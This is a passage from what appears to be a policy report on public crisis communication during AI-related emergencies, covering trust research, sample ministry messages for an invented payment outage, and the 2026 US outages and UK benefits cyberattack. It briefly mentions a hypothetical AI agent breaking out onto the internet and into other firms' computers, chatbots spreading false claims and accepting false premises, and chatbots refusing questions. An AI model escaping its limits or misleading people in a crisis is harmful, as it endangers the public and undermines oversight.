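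Other results conflict with these. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust; 23 of the studies found no effect. This is reassuring for officials who fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust, but it does not support the idea that candour wins trust straight away.

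The effect of admitting uncertainty seems to depend on the kind. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which combined 43 articles, found that admitting a gap in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a negative effect (d = −0.12). The amount of uncertainty may matter too. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Stanford University, 2019) reported that giving a best and worst case for sea level rise increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, but trust declined when the scientists also acknowledged that storms could make the effects worse in ways they couldn't fully predict.

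Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues found that telling people uncertainty is normal eased some negative reactions to messages about Covid-19. But *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a Spanish study of an imaginary flu outbreak in which admitting uncertainty lowered trust in the health ministry, even when the message said uncertainty was normal. Gretton and Mastroianni found no research on the effects of admitting uncertainty repeatedly, as officials would have to during a long investigation.

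Prior beliefs may explain some of the conflict. In van der Bles and colleagues' migration experiment, people's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty. But in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) concluded that the effect of communicating uncertainty on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. After an outage, someone already convinced that AI caused it might therefore hear "we are not sure" as evasion.

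*The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* notes that some researchers argue communicating uncertainty can "do more harm than good". The objection is strongest when the advice itself is uncertain. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports that in trials in Norway and the United States, people were less likely to say they would wear glasses against Covid-19 after reading how uncertain the benefit was. That may be a reasonable response to weak evidence. Still, officials should say which part they are unsure about, because people who hear that the cause is uncertain could easily conclude that the precautions are optional.

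None of these experiments involved an AI emergency, in which people might have to decide how to buy food when their cards don't work. Most asked people at home about statistics or vaccines, and most of the studies that Dries and colleagues combined in 2026 used imaginary communicators. The results are a reasonable starting point, but they can't show how a frightened public would react to a real AI emergency.

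### Over-reassurance

Over-reassurance means telling people that things are safer or better understood than the evidence shows. Officials can do this without lying. In 1990, when British consumers were worried about mad cow disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. A public inquiry later found that officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake and left the public feeling betrayed.

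A moderate reassurance can remain true after bad news. The CDC manual quotes its director, Thomas Frieden, who said in July 2014 that Ebola "poses little risk to the U.S. general population". Two months later, doctors in Dallas diagnosed a patient with Ebola, and two of his nurses caught it. Frieden's statement was still true because he had said "little risk" instead of "no risk" and had limited it to the general population, though it would have been little comfort to nurses in Dallas.

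Claims of absolute safety may not work even in the short term. According to research cited in *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, people are more likely to mistrust them than admissions of uncertainty.

In an AI emergency, it is safer for officials to report what somebody has checked, such as "we have stopped the copies at these two companies and are looking for others". "There is no evidence that AI was involved" is a particularly tempting phrase, but it could mean either that investigators have examined the system's records and found nothing or that nobody has looked. "We have shut the system down" is also tempting, but it could mislead people if officials have stopped one copy and don't know whether others exist.

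### Being first and being right

The CDC's first two principles of crisis communication, "be first" and "be right", can conflict. A quick statement is more likely to be wrong, and a carefully checked one may arrive after people have acted. If officials make six independent factual claims in the first hour, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With two claims, it is 81%. This is a reason to make few factual claims early on, though officials can still give detailed instructions.

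The claims people need soonest are usually the easiest to check, so officials can publish advice immediately and wait for better evidence before explaining the cause.

A ministry can also save time by approving most of a message in advance, with blanks for the place and time. It should draft the correction too, so that it can withdraw a false alert faster than Hawaii did.

### One spokesperson or several?

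The CDC's five pitfalls of crisis communication include public power struggles and mixed messages from multiple experts, which suggests using a single spokesperson. But Mileti and Sorensen thought people were most likely to believe a warning that came from a mixture of sources, such as a mayor, scientists and the Red Cross. Officials can follow both pieces of advice by having several people deliver the same message.

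Research on disagreement supports this compromise. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people tend to trust experts less when they contradict each other than when they all agree that the answer is uncertain. If the experts do disagree, hiding it would be another form of over-reassurance. They could instead issue a joint statement that explains where they differ and what evidence would settle it. Gretton and Mastroianni warn that people who already distrust scientists may take consensus as a sign of collusion.

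A single official can give every scheduled update, while doctors, bank managers and local leaders repeat the advice to people who know them. The government has to choose that official beforehand, or several departments may each call a press conference.

### What is different about AI

Fewer people can picture what a faulty AI model does than can picture a flood, and some will think of films, so officials should describe the effects in ordinary terms. Instead of "an autonomous agent exceeded its sandbox permissions", they might say "an AI program that a company was testing got onto the internet and broke into another company's computers". Vivid words such as "rogue" and "escaped" suggest a motive or a physical creature, and don't tell anybody what to do. It also helps to say what people needn't do. If phones are safe to use, a message should say so, because some people will wonder whether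 to switch them off.

In floods and epidemics, officials can usually turn to scientists with no stake in the answer, but after an AI failure the best-informed expert may work for the company at fault. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports experiments in which people were relatively insensitive to signs that a scientist had a conflict of interest, so officials can't rely on the public to allow for a company's interests. They should make clear who is making each claim and whether anyone else has checked it. They could say, for example, "The developer says its system was not involved. We have not confirmed this." An early denial could be sincere but wrong, because a developer may be slow to recognise its own system's part, as OpenAI was in July.

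Some details would help attackers if published. If someone has tricked an AI system into approving false refunds, customers need to know to check their accounts, but they don't need the exact wording that fooled the system, which criminals could copy within minutes. Officials can send that wording privately to the companies that use the system and need it. Similarly, security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details.

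Officials may have to withhold details of a flaw for much longer if the model is open-weight, because old copies keep the flaw. The developer of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user, and the details are then usually safe to publish.

Secrecy can also protect a company or a minister from embarrassment. A reasonable safeguard is for officials to say that they are withholding some information, explain what type of harm releasing it could cause, and set a date to review the decision. Someone outside the government, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee, should be able to see the withheld information.

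### An invented payment outage

In a hypothetical scenario, card payments begin to fail across a country at 9 a.m. on a Friday. Its five payment companies all use the same AI system to check for fraud. An engineer at one of them suspects that the system is rejecting genuine payments, but a faulty update elsewhere or a cyberattack could look the same. The finance ministry publishes its first message 40 minutes later.

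> Finance ministry, Friday, 9.40 a.m. Card payments are failing in many shops across the country. We do not know the cause yet. Please pay in cash if you have it, and put off anything you don't need to buy today. If you need medicine and can't pay, your usual pharmacy will give you three days' supply now and charge you later. Nobody from your bank or the government will ring you to ask for your PIN. Our next update is at 11 a.m., on national radio and on this page, even if we have nothing new.

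The message contains all five parts of a warning. It avoids the phrase "technical problem", which many people would take to mean that nobody had attacked the system. It doesn't say that cash machines are working, because the ministry hasn't checked them and they may soon run out of cash. The ministry can make the pharmacy offer only because it arranged it with pharmacies before the emergency.

The message also leaves out AI, because so far only one engineer suspects it and shoppers would do the same thing whether or not the engineer was right. If a journalist asks about AI, however, the spokesperson should confirm that engineers are checking the fraud system along with other possible causes, since a denial would be false.

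By the sixth hour, the ministry knows more.

> Finance ministry, Friday, 3 p.m. About one card payment in three is still failing. Engineers expect most cards to work again between 8 p.m. today and noon tomorrow, so please plan to use cash until noon. They do not yet know the cause, but are examining three possibilities: a faulty update, a cyberattack, and an error in an AI system that checks payments for fraud. As a precaution, payment companies are going back to older fraud checks, which will take several hours. Please check your statement for payments you don't recognise. Banks have compared six in ten accounts with last night's records and found no money missing. They expect to finish tonight. You can still get medicine without paying. We will publish the next update at 6 p.m.

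The ministry gives a range for the repair time because engineers can now estimate it, and tells people to plan for the later end. It mentions AI because the companies are replacing the fraud system and hundreds of employees know why. If the news leaked first, the ministry would seem to have hidden it. Listing what engineers are examining isn't speculation, but saying which cause is most likely without evidence would be.

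"Six in ten accounts" is less reassuring than "your money is safe", but it will still be true if the banks find a problem in the other accounts. The sentence about older fraud checks is the hardest to justify, because thieves will read it too. But it gives customers a reason to check their statements, and the ministry limits the risk by not saying which companies have changed over or what the older checks miss.

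The third message comes on the second day.

> Finance ministry, Saturday, 9 a.m. Card payments are working again almost everywhere. The AI system that checks for fraud was rejecting genuine payments. The five companies replaced it at different times, and each time payments recovered within minutes. We do not yet know why the system went wrong, and we have not ruled out an attack. The system will stay off until engineers from the central bank have tested it. Banks have now checked every account and found no money missing. If a shop charged you twice, your bank will refund you by Wednesday. Yesterday some pharmacies turned people away because we had not told them in time that the medicine offer had begun. If this happened to you, please go back today. We will give the next update on Sunday at 9 a.m., or sooner if anything changes.

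The ministry can now say what failed, and it gives evidence that people can judge for themselves. It treats why the system failed as a separate question, because an attacker could have tampered with the system. The central bank will do the testing because the supplier has an interest in a quick restart. The ministry also corrects its mistake where it published the original advice and tells the people affected what to do next.

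These messages follow the research, but nobody has tested them. Before an emergency, a ministry could test similar drafts on a few hundred people by asking what they thought had happened and what they would do next. If many thought hackers had emptied their bank accounts, the ministry would still have time to change the wording.

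## What did the outages of November 2026 show?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, technical failures in the United States disrupted email, air travel, banking, phone services and a classified intelligence network. Officials had to explain the failures while engineers were still investigating, and many voters suspected an attack. At the end of the month, the UK government had to explain a real cyberattack on the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. People in both countries asked whether AI was involved, though neither case was an AI emergency of the kind described earlier.

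### Four working days

The table lists the cause each organisation or its overseers had given by 18 November. It draws mainly on ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and on a Bloomberg article by Stone, Gallagher and Robertson (2026), *Tech Paranoia Intensifies After Outages Roil Public Trust*.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
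| Thursday 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A bug that struck during a routine rerouting of user traffic |
| Friday 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications, so all US flights stopped | Work to replace old copper wire |
| Monday 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions slowed down | A software bug |
| Monday 16 November | United Airlines | About 150 flights left late | A "technology issue" |
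| Tuesday 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and staff tools | An internal update |
| Tuesday 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue |
| Tuesday 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network for internal messages | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Microsoft's bug had gone undetected since July, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026), which carried Reuters reporting.

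The FAA's failure had the most visible effects. A contractor was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas when a router began sending other routers on the air traffic network far too many connection requests. The excess data overwhelmed an older system. The FAA then grounded flights for four and a half hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001.

A fault at Chase, the largest US bank, delayed online services at several other banks. Users of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the money transfer app Zelle also reported problems that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories—and Finger-Pointing* (2026).

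United's explanation was vaguer. The pilots' union said the fault affected several apps pilots use, including crew messaging. Stone and colleagues trace the fault to an unnamed agency's ageing communications equipment, but that sounds more like the FAA's failure three days earlier.

Apple's update locked some employees out of internal systems, but only a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of customers reported trouble. The NSA told some staff to arrive late at its headquarters, according to a person familiar with the matter.

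Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told reporters that if all this was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". How unlikely it was depends on which outages one counts. Suppose that outages big enough for national news happen independently, at an invented average rate of one every five working days. About 5% of four-day stretches would then contain three or more, so Americans would see such a cluster almost every year. Only about one stretch in 50,000 would contain seven or more.

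Outages at Microsoft, the FAA and Chase would have made the news in any week. A sign-in fault at a hotel chain probably wouldn't have, but by Tuesday reporters were looking for outages. A fair count of the outages is therefore between three and seven. Even a very unlikely cluster wouldn't point to an attack, because organisations all hurrying to update their systems could also fail in the same week.

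### Did AI play a part?

One theory is that AI tools contributed indirectly by finding security flaws, which organisations rushed to fix with software patches that overwhelmed their systems. The Washington Sun, citing three sources, reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately given members of Congress this explanation, but Reuters could not verify the report. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed the report under a headline that goes further than the evidence. The banks' supposed admission was an anonymous account of private conversations, and it concerned human decisions about patches, not a malfunctioning AI system.

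On 17 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox Business that the NSA's outage came from patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaw, found with AI in October, could have let hackers take control of servers remotely. Clayton thought system upgrades had probably caused the other outages too. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, similarly said that AI was putting companies and agencies under enormous pressure to patch many systems at once.

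Recent announcements make this plausible. In July Google said it had found 433 bugs in its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. In June the NSA and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes alliance urged organisations to patch faster, because AI was shortening the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it. Patching faster usually leaves less time to test each patch.

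Christiaan Beek, of the cybersecurity firm Rapid7, cautioned that nothing in the public record suggested rushed security updates had caused the latest outages. He added that complex systems "fail in boring ways far more often than because of an adversary".

Clayton's statement is an exception to Beek's point, but only for the NSA. The FAA's trouble began with a wiring job. If Microsoft's bug dated from July, it can't have come from a fix for a flaw found in October, though an earlier patch might have introduced it. Apple blamed an update without saying what it was for, and Chase's "software bug" could fit almost any theory. As of 18 November, the patching theory had good support for one outage but fitted the most disruptive one badly.

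Other people suspected job cuts, though The Straits Times found no evidence that job losses had led to any of the disruptions. Microsoft had offered buyouts to a quarter of its workforce a month before its outage. United said in 2025 that advances in AI had helped it cut its management headcount by 4%, and it planned to cut another 4% in 2026. The FAA had lost staff too, and Congress had warned that the agency's hurried modernisation was badly organised and could cause outages. Liz Fong-Jones, who has worked on software resilience for 20 years, pointed out that experienced staff help make a system resilient. Cuts could therefore make an outage last longer even if they didn't cause it.

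People had reason to wonder whether an attack had caused the outages. Clients of the insurance company Marsh had reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May.

### What officials said

Most of the senior officials' statements came on a single day, five days after the first outage.

| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Officials, about the grounded flights | Old technology was to blame |
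| 17 November | President Donald Trump, in Manila | "Things like that happen. It's fine." |
| 17 November | Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser | The outages were "unsettling" but unrelated, and there was "zero evidence" of hostile action |
| 17 November | Markwayne Mullin, homeland security secretary | "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack"; new technology had overwhelmed very old systems |
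| 17 November | Jay Clayton | No signs of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, and "we can be fairly confident in that" |
| 17 November | NSA | A "temporary degradation", with critical work unaffected |
| Around the same time | FBI | Criminals and state-backed hackers want to use AI to automate attacks |

Their main claim, that they had seen no sign of an attack, was consistent with the causes the companies and agencies had given. Clayton made this claim most carefully, distinguishing coordinated attacks from state-sponsored ones, saying how confident he was, and offering another explanation.

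Mullin's figure at least left room for doubt, but it isn't clear where he got it or what it covered. If he meant that each of the seven outages independently had a 98% chance of being innocent, the probability that none was an attack would be 0.98⁷, or about 87%. If he meant all seven together, it would be 98%. A nervous listener might also notice that 98% leaves a 1-in-50 chance that the country was under attack.

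Rubio called the outages completely unrelated on the same day that Clayton gave the same explanation for most of them. Both could be right, since two companies can have separate faults while rushing to upgrade. But many people would have heard a contradiction. Clayton's account was more useful because it suggested that more outages were likely while the upgrades continued.

The NSA's statement may have been accurate but incomplete. If Clayton was right, the "routine maintenance" included fixing a serious flaw that AI had helped someone find. The agency may have had security reasons for not mentioning the flaw, but its wording was bound to seem evasive once Clayton described it.

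Trump was answering a reporter's question during a foreign trip. Most of the failed services were already working again or soon would be, so "It's fine" was a reasonable description of them. But it didn't address the worry that the next failure might be worse, and he gave no technical cause or evidence.

The FBI's warning was consistent with the reassurances, because these outages could have been accidents even while the danger from AI-assisted hacking was growing. Officials could have explained in a single message that the outages looked like faults, that the risk of attack was also rising, and that the repairs meant to reduce that risk might cause more short outages. They could then have told households whether to keep some cash or a few days' food. None of the statements in the table included this advice, and many shoppers had already decided for themselves whether to stock up.

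### What people did and believed

Purchases of long-lasting food, water and batteries surged at the retailer Costco, and most of its expensive generators had sold out online by Sunday 15 November. Analysts raised their target for Costco's share price from $1,100 to $1,150. Stone and colleagues call this a "panic-buying spree", although buying supplies isn't panic as disaster researchers use the term. It's also hard to tell from this evidence how much customers bought, because a price target only forecasts what shares will be worth, and a shop can sell out of generators quickly if it stocks only a few.

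The buying was under way by that Sunday, when only Microsoft and the FAA had failed, and two days before the statements by Trump, Rubio, Mullin and Clayton. Those statements can't have started it, though earlier silence might have contributed.

YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) describes a survey for The Economist taken after the outages, from 20 to 23 November. In it, 65% of Americans said they were worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. The two-thirds who thought outages had become more frequent than usual were probably just following the news, and their answer isn't a sign of distrust.

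Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. Its *Tech Troubles* reports that 46% thought the problems were "part of a coordinated cyber-attack on U.S. infrastructure", 28% thought they were just a coincidence, and 26% weren't sure. The margin of error is three percentage points, so suspicion of an attack was clearly the most common view, but not a majority one. Likely voters may also differ from other adults.

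The poll's answer options are a bigger limitation than its margin of error. As Rasmussen reports them, the results have no category for outages with a shared cause but no attacker, which was roughly what Clayton and Warner had described. A voter who agreed with them would have rejected "coincidence" and might have chosen the attack as the closest answer or said "not sure". The 46% may therefore include some people who didn't believe that anyone had attacked the country.

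Stone and colleagues argue that the lack of quick, clear answers helped conspiracy theorists and unreliable influencers spread their own explanations. Some viral posts blamed a foreign government, and others blamed extraterrestrials. The argument is sensible and fits older research on how people fill gaps in official warnings, but the polls can't show that poor messaging caused the distrust.

Both surveys took place after the main statements, so they can't show how opinion changed. They also don't compare people who heard the officials with people who didn't. The published answers are about cyberattacks and outages, and someone can fear a cyberattack while trusting the government to deal with it. Many Americans were already worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll released in September, 73% were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence. Four working days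 of failures might have alarmed people whatever anyone said, and the 46% might have been higher without the reassurances.

An experiment could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could show Trump's statement to one randomly chosen group, Clayton's to another and neither to a third, then ask all three what they thought had happened.

### How the UK explained an attack

On the night of Thursday 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected a problem on its systems and began taking online services down. At 8.11 the next morning, it published a short notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). The title was bland, but the first sentence disclosed a "cyber incident". The department said it had taken the services offline as a precaution, would pay pensions and benefits as normal, and would never message people to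 ask for their bank details. The last point was useful because criminals often impersonate organisations in the news.

The notice was weaker on what to do. It told people who couldn't use a service to "try again later", without saying when or offering another way to get help. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reported that the 8.4 million claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, could not reach the online journals they use to manage their claims. The minister in charge, Pat McFadden, called the incident serious and said he couldn't yet say more about its cause.

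The explanation became more definite over the next three days. On Saturday the department confirmed a deliberate attack, describing it as an attempt to get into its systems without authorisation (Pylas, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, 2026). On Sunday Lucy Powell, the education secretary, warned that such attacks could become "potentially more frequent" (The News International, *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks*, 2026). On Monday the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers had used AI.

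British officials admitted early that they didn't know the cause, and then added to their account without having to withdraw any of it. American officials spent more of their time ruling out an attack. But the British had an easier job, because they had only one victim, which belonged to the government, and they were confirming an attack rather than trying to prove that none had happened. In the United States, five of the seven organisations were private companies that held their own evidence. To compare how well the two approaches worked, pollsters would need to ask the same questions in both countries.

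The British account was weakest on AI's role. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" that the attackers had used AI. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. The government had not disclosed which agency made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

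Speed alone is modest evidence that an attack used AI, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. As an invented example, suppose that half of all attacks on ministries use AI, and that 90% of those are as fast as this one, compared with 45% of the rest. Seeing a fast attack would then raise the probability that AI was used from 50% to 67%. The "nature" of the attack might be much stronger evidence, but the government hadn't described it. Given what the public knew, "suggested" was the better word.

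The answer also made little difference to what other organisations should do. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, had recently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but said the attacks weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness and basic defences still mattered.

The department should have been more careful with its promise about payments. Some claimants reported late or missing money, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), a secondary account. That account doesn't establish whether the attack was responsible, and a few payments may go wrong in any week. The government moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines, which would have given claimants a better option than trying the website again.

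By 3 December claimants could use Universal Credit accounts again, but the Department for Work and Pensions warned that access might be intermittent at first, as Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*. This was more cautious than simply announcing that the service was back. On the same day a minister told Parliament, in *Department for Work and Pensions* (Snowden and Greenwood, 2026), that the department had not estimated the cost and would restore the remaining services when it was safe.

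Nobody yet knew for certain whether the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham said there was "no evidence at this point" that they had, although some of the affected systems held it. The words "at this point" were important. After criminals attacked the Legal Aid Agency in 2025, the government said that the stolen records dated from 2007 onwards. In October 2026 the minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that some were older, with the earliest found so far dating from 1978 (*Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident*, Sackman, 2026). Analysts had needed more than a year to discover this, so the department's first few days of checking could not have settled whether its own claimants' data had been stolen.

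## How can accurate information get through?

A clear official message can still fail to reach people because false content crowds it out or because the phones and websites that should carry it have stopped working. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* describes an invented crisis, developed in expert workshops, in which both happen at once. People lose access to their bank records, customer service lines go down and deepfake news reports spread online. These problems need different remedies, such as labels for fake videos and battery radios for people without a connection.

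### How people have used AI after crises

In February 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the UK's Alan Turing Institute, published the study *Adding Fuel to the Fire*. Its researchers reviewed existing work, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to create or spread misleading content. *Riot Starter*, by CETaS researcher Sam Stockwell (2026), describes several such cases.

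| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| Murders in Southport, UK, July 2024 | People made AI songs and images that encouraged attacks on minorities, and an AI-driven website published a false name for the suspect |
| India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | The chatbot Grok presented old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike |
| Car ramming at Liverpool FC's victory parade, May 2025 | Fake accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker |
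| Israel–Iran conflict, June 2025 | Both sides circulated AI videos of missile strikes on cities |
| Shooting of Charlie Kirk, US, September 2025 | Amateur detectives used AI to sharpen blurry FBI photos, which changed the suspect's face and shirt |
| Bondi Beach attack, Australia, December 2025 | A pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image of a survivor "staging" his injuries, which people viewed more than 10 million times |

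Some of those responsible mainly wanted money. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* (2026) quotes the study's finding that Channel3Now, the website that published the false name, used a provider that offers AI content to people "seeking passive income". CETaS therefore wants Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to investigate the advertising that pays for such sites.

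The researchers were looking for crises in which AI played a part, so their count doesn't show how common such crises are or how much worse AI made them. The Southport rumours also spread through social media algorithms and posts by influential political figures, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. In the same article, Stockwell estimates that only 4–5% of disinformation in the 2024 European elections came from AI tools. People spread rumours after disasters long before AI existed, but AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce while an event is still unfolding.

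CETaS proposes a crisis-response protocol in which the government would monitor agreed indicators of AI-related threats, set severity thresholds for escalating them, and arrange in advance to exchange data with AI companies. Suppose someone released a fake recording of a minister telling a city to evacuate. Officials might track how fast it was spreading and whether roads were filling up. Once the threat passed a threshold, they would ask the company whose tool had produced the recording to help find other copies.

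The thresholds would be hard to set because reach is a poor measure of danger. Grok named an innocent man as Kirk's killer, a mistake that could get someone hurt even if only a few hundred people saw it. A fake evacuation order could also do most of its damage within one city.

### Asking a chatbot what has happened

A chatbot's training ends before a new crisis begins, so the chatbot has to search the web and summarise what it finds. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested how well six chatbots do this. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. GPT-5 scored 85%, and the small, older GPT-4o-mini scored 69%.

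People in an emergency ask questions without listing five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day test, chatbots' average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. False details in the questions lowered accuracy even more. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored only 19–70% when the researchers added a false detail, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A frightened customer might well include one by asking "Why has the government frozen our accounts?" when it hasn't.

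Several of these models now have successors, which may do better. The more durable finding is that over 70% of the errors came from searching, when the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right page, it almost always answered correctly. Officials can therefore help by quickly publishing their advice as a plain web page that chatbots' search tools are allowed to read. They should also publish it in every language many residents speak, because accuracy in Hindi was only 79%, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

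Chatbots can also handle falsehoods better than a web search. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a July test of six chatbots on 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. NPR, a US broadcaster, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the falsehood was true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

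Some of these falsehoods were months old, and fact-checkers had already dealt with them. The first hours of an emergency are harder. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools make more mistakes when unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) also reports that Google's summaries failed to recognise at least ten misleading video clips, including some that people had linked to wars and a plane crash.

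Chatbots could decline to answer until the facts are clearer. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots refused 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. Over the same period, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. Refusing to answer is safer than giving a wrong evacuation route, but it also keeps users from getting a correct one. CETaS instead suggests a pop-up warning that answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. Because the warning would appear on accurate and inaccurate answers alike, users might soon learn to ignore it. A prominent link to the official page would let them check the answer.

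### Imitating officials

During the 2025 conflict with India, a deepfake appeared to show Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. A month later, another showed the country's defence minister claiming that Pakistan had warned Iran of Israel's coming attack. *Meta Oversight Board*, Stockwell's evidence to the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes both (Stockwell, 2025). He thought that fakes like the second could have made it harder to stop the war from spreading if more people had seen them.

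In a YouGov poll for the annual report of the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), only 3% of UK adults said it was very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Some officials add to the problem. Stockwell notes that Iran's supreme leader posted an AI image of missile strikes, and that Israel's foreign minister posted an AI video of the bombing of a prison in Tehran. Such posts make it harder for the public to treat synthetic imagery as a sign of forgery.

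An impersonator may need to fool only a few people in key positions. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In an AI emergency, an impersonator could ring a cloud provider's night-time contact and order a shutdown, or tell a hospital to switch a faulty model back on. The simplest defence is for the person who takes the call to hang up and ring back on a number agreed beforehand. This takes a minute or two and works however good the imitation is, provided the phones are working and nobody has taken over the number.

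### When the channels themselves fail

The table shows what four channels need in order to work when internet services have failed.

| Channel | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | The operator's central network, powered masts, charged phones | One fault can silence a whole operator |
| Broadcast radio | A studio, a link to the transmitter, power for the transmitter, battery or car radios | Many homes have no battery radio |
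| Printed notice | Paper, a printer or pens, people to deliver it | It is slow and hard to withdraw |
| Local network | People and meeting places agreed beforehand, and a source of checked information | Coverage is uneven, and messages change as people repeat them |

In many countries, phone alerts use cell broadcast. An official writes a message and marks an area on a map. The phone operators pass the message to their masts in that area, and each mast transmits it once to every compatible phone in range. The phone needs no internet connection, and the sender needs no phone numbers. Ordinary text messages go out one at a time, so they can be delayed when a network is busy, but a broadcast takes up no more capacity for a million phones than for ten. The alert itself has to contain the essential advice, because people may be unable to open a website for instructions.

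Alerts also fail if the mobile operator's network goes down. In July 2022, a faulty update at the Canadian operator Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, many of whom could not call emergency services or receive alerts. The company's engineers struggled to reach each other because their phones used the same network. Emergency teams could avoid this by carrying SIM cards from more than one operator.

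Radio is simpler, because one transmitter can cover a large region and listeners need only a cheap battery set or a car radio. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, mobile coverage faded as the masts' batteries ran down, and people gathered around radios in the street. The United States has equipped more than 70 radio stations with generators and fuel so that they can keep broadcasting in a national emergency. Other stations pick up their alerts over the air and repeat them, so a warning can cross the country without the internet. Smart speakers and radio apps don't help, because they need an internet connection.

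Paper is slower still, but it can work when everything else has failed. After the 2011 tsunami flooded their presses, staff at a newspaper in Ishinomaki, Japan, wrote reports by hand for six days and posted them where survivors had gathered. An old notice may stay on the wall after the advice has changed, so each one should show when it was written, when it expires and where the next one will appear.

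Local networks can carry these notices and send questions back. Wellington, New Zealand, has chosen schools and other buildings as emergency hubs that residents can open themselves. Amateur radio operators can link such hubs over long distances. Some apps pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, but people have to install them before the internet fails, and enough users have to be close together.

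Using several channels helps more if they don't all fail together. In a hypothetical town, a phone alert reaches 80% of people, radio reaches 50%, and notices and neighbours together reach 40%. If these chances are independent, at least one message reaches 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6), or 94%, of people. If the phone masts lose power, the other channels still reach 70%. If the radio transmitter also loses power and has no generator, notices and neighbours reach only 40%. The real figures would probably be lower, because someone who lives alone without a phone may also be the person no neighbour visits.

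### Proving that a message is genuine

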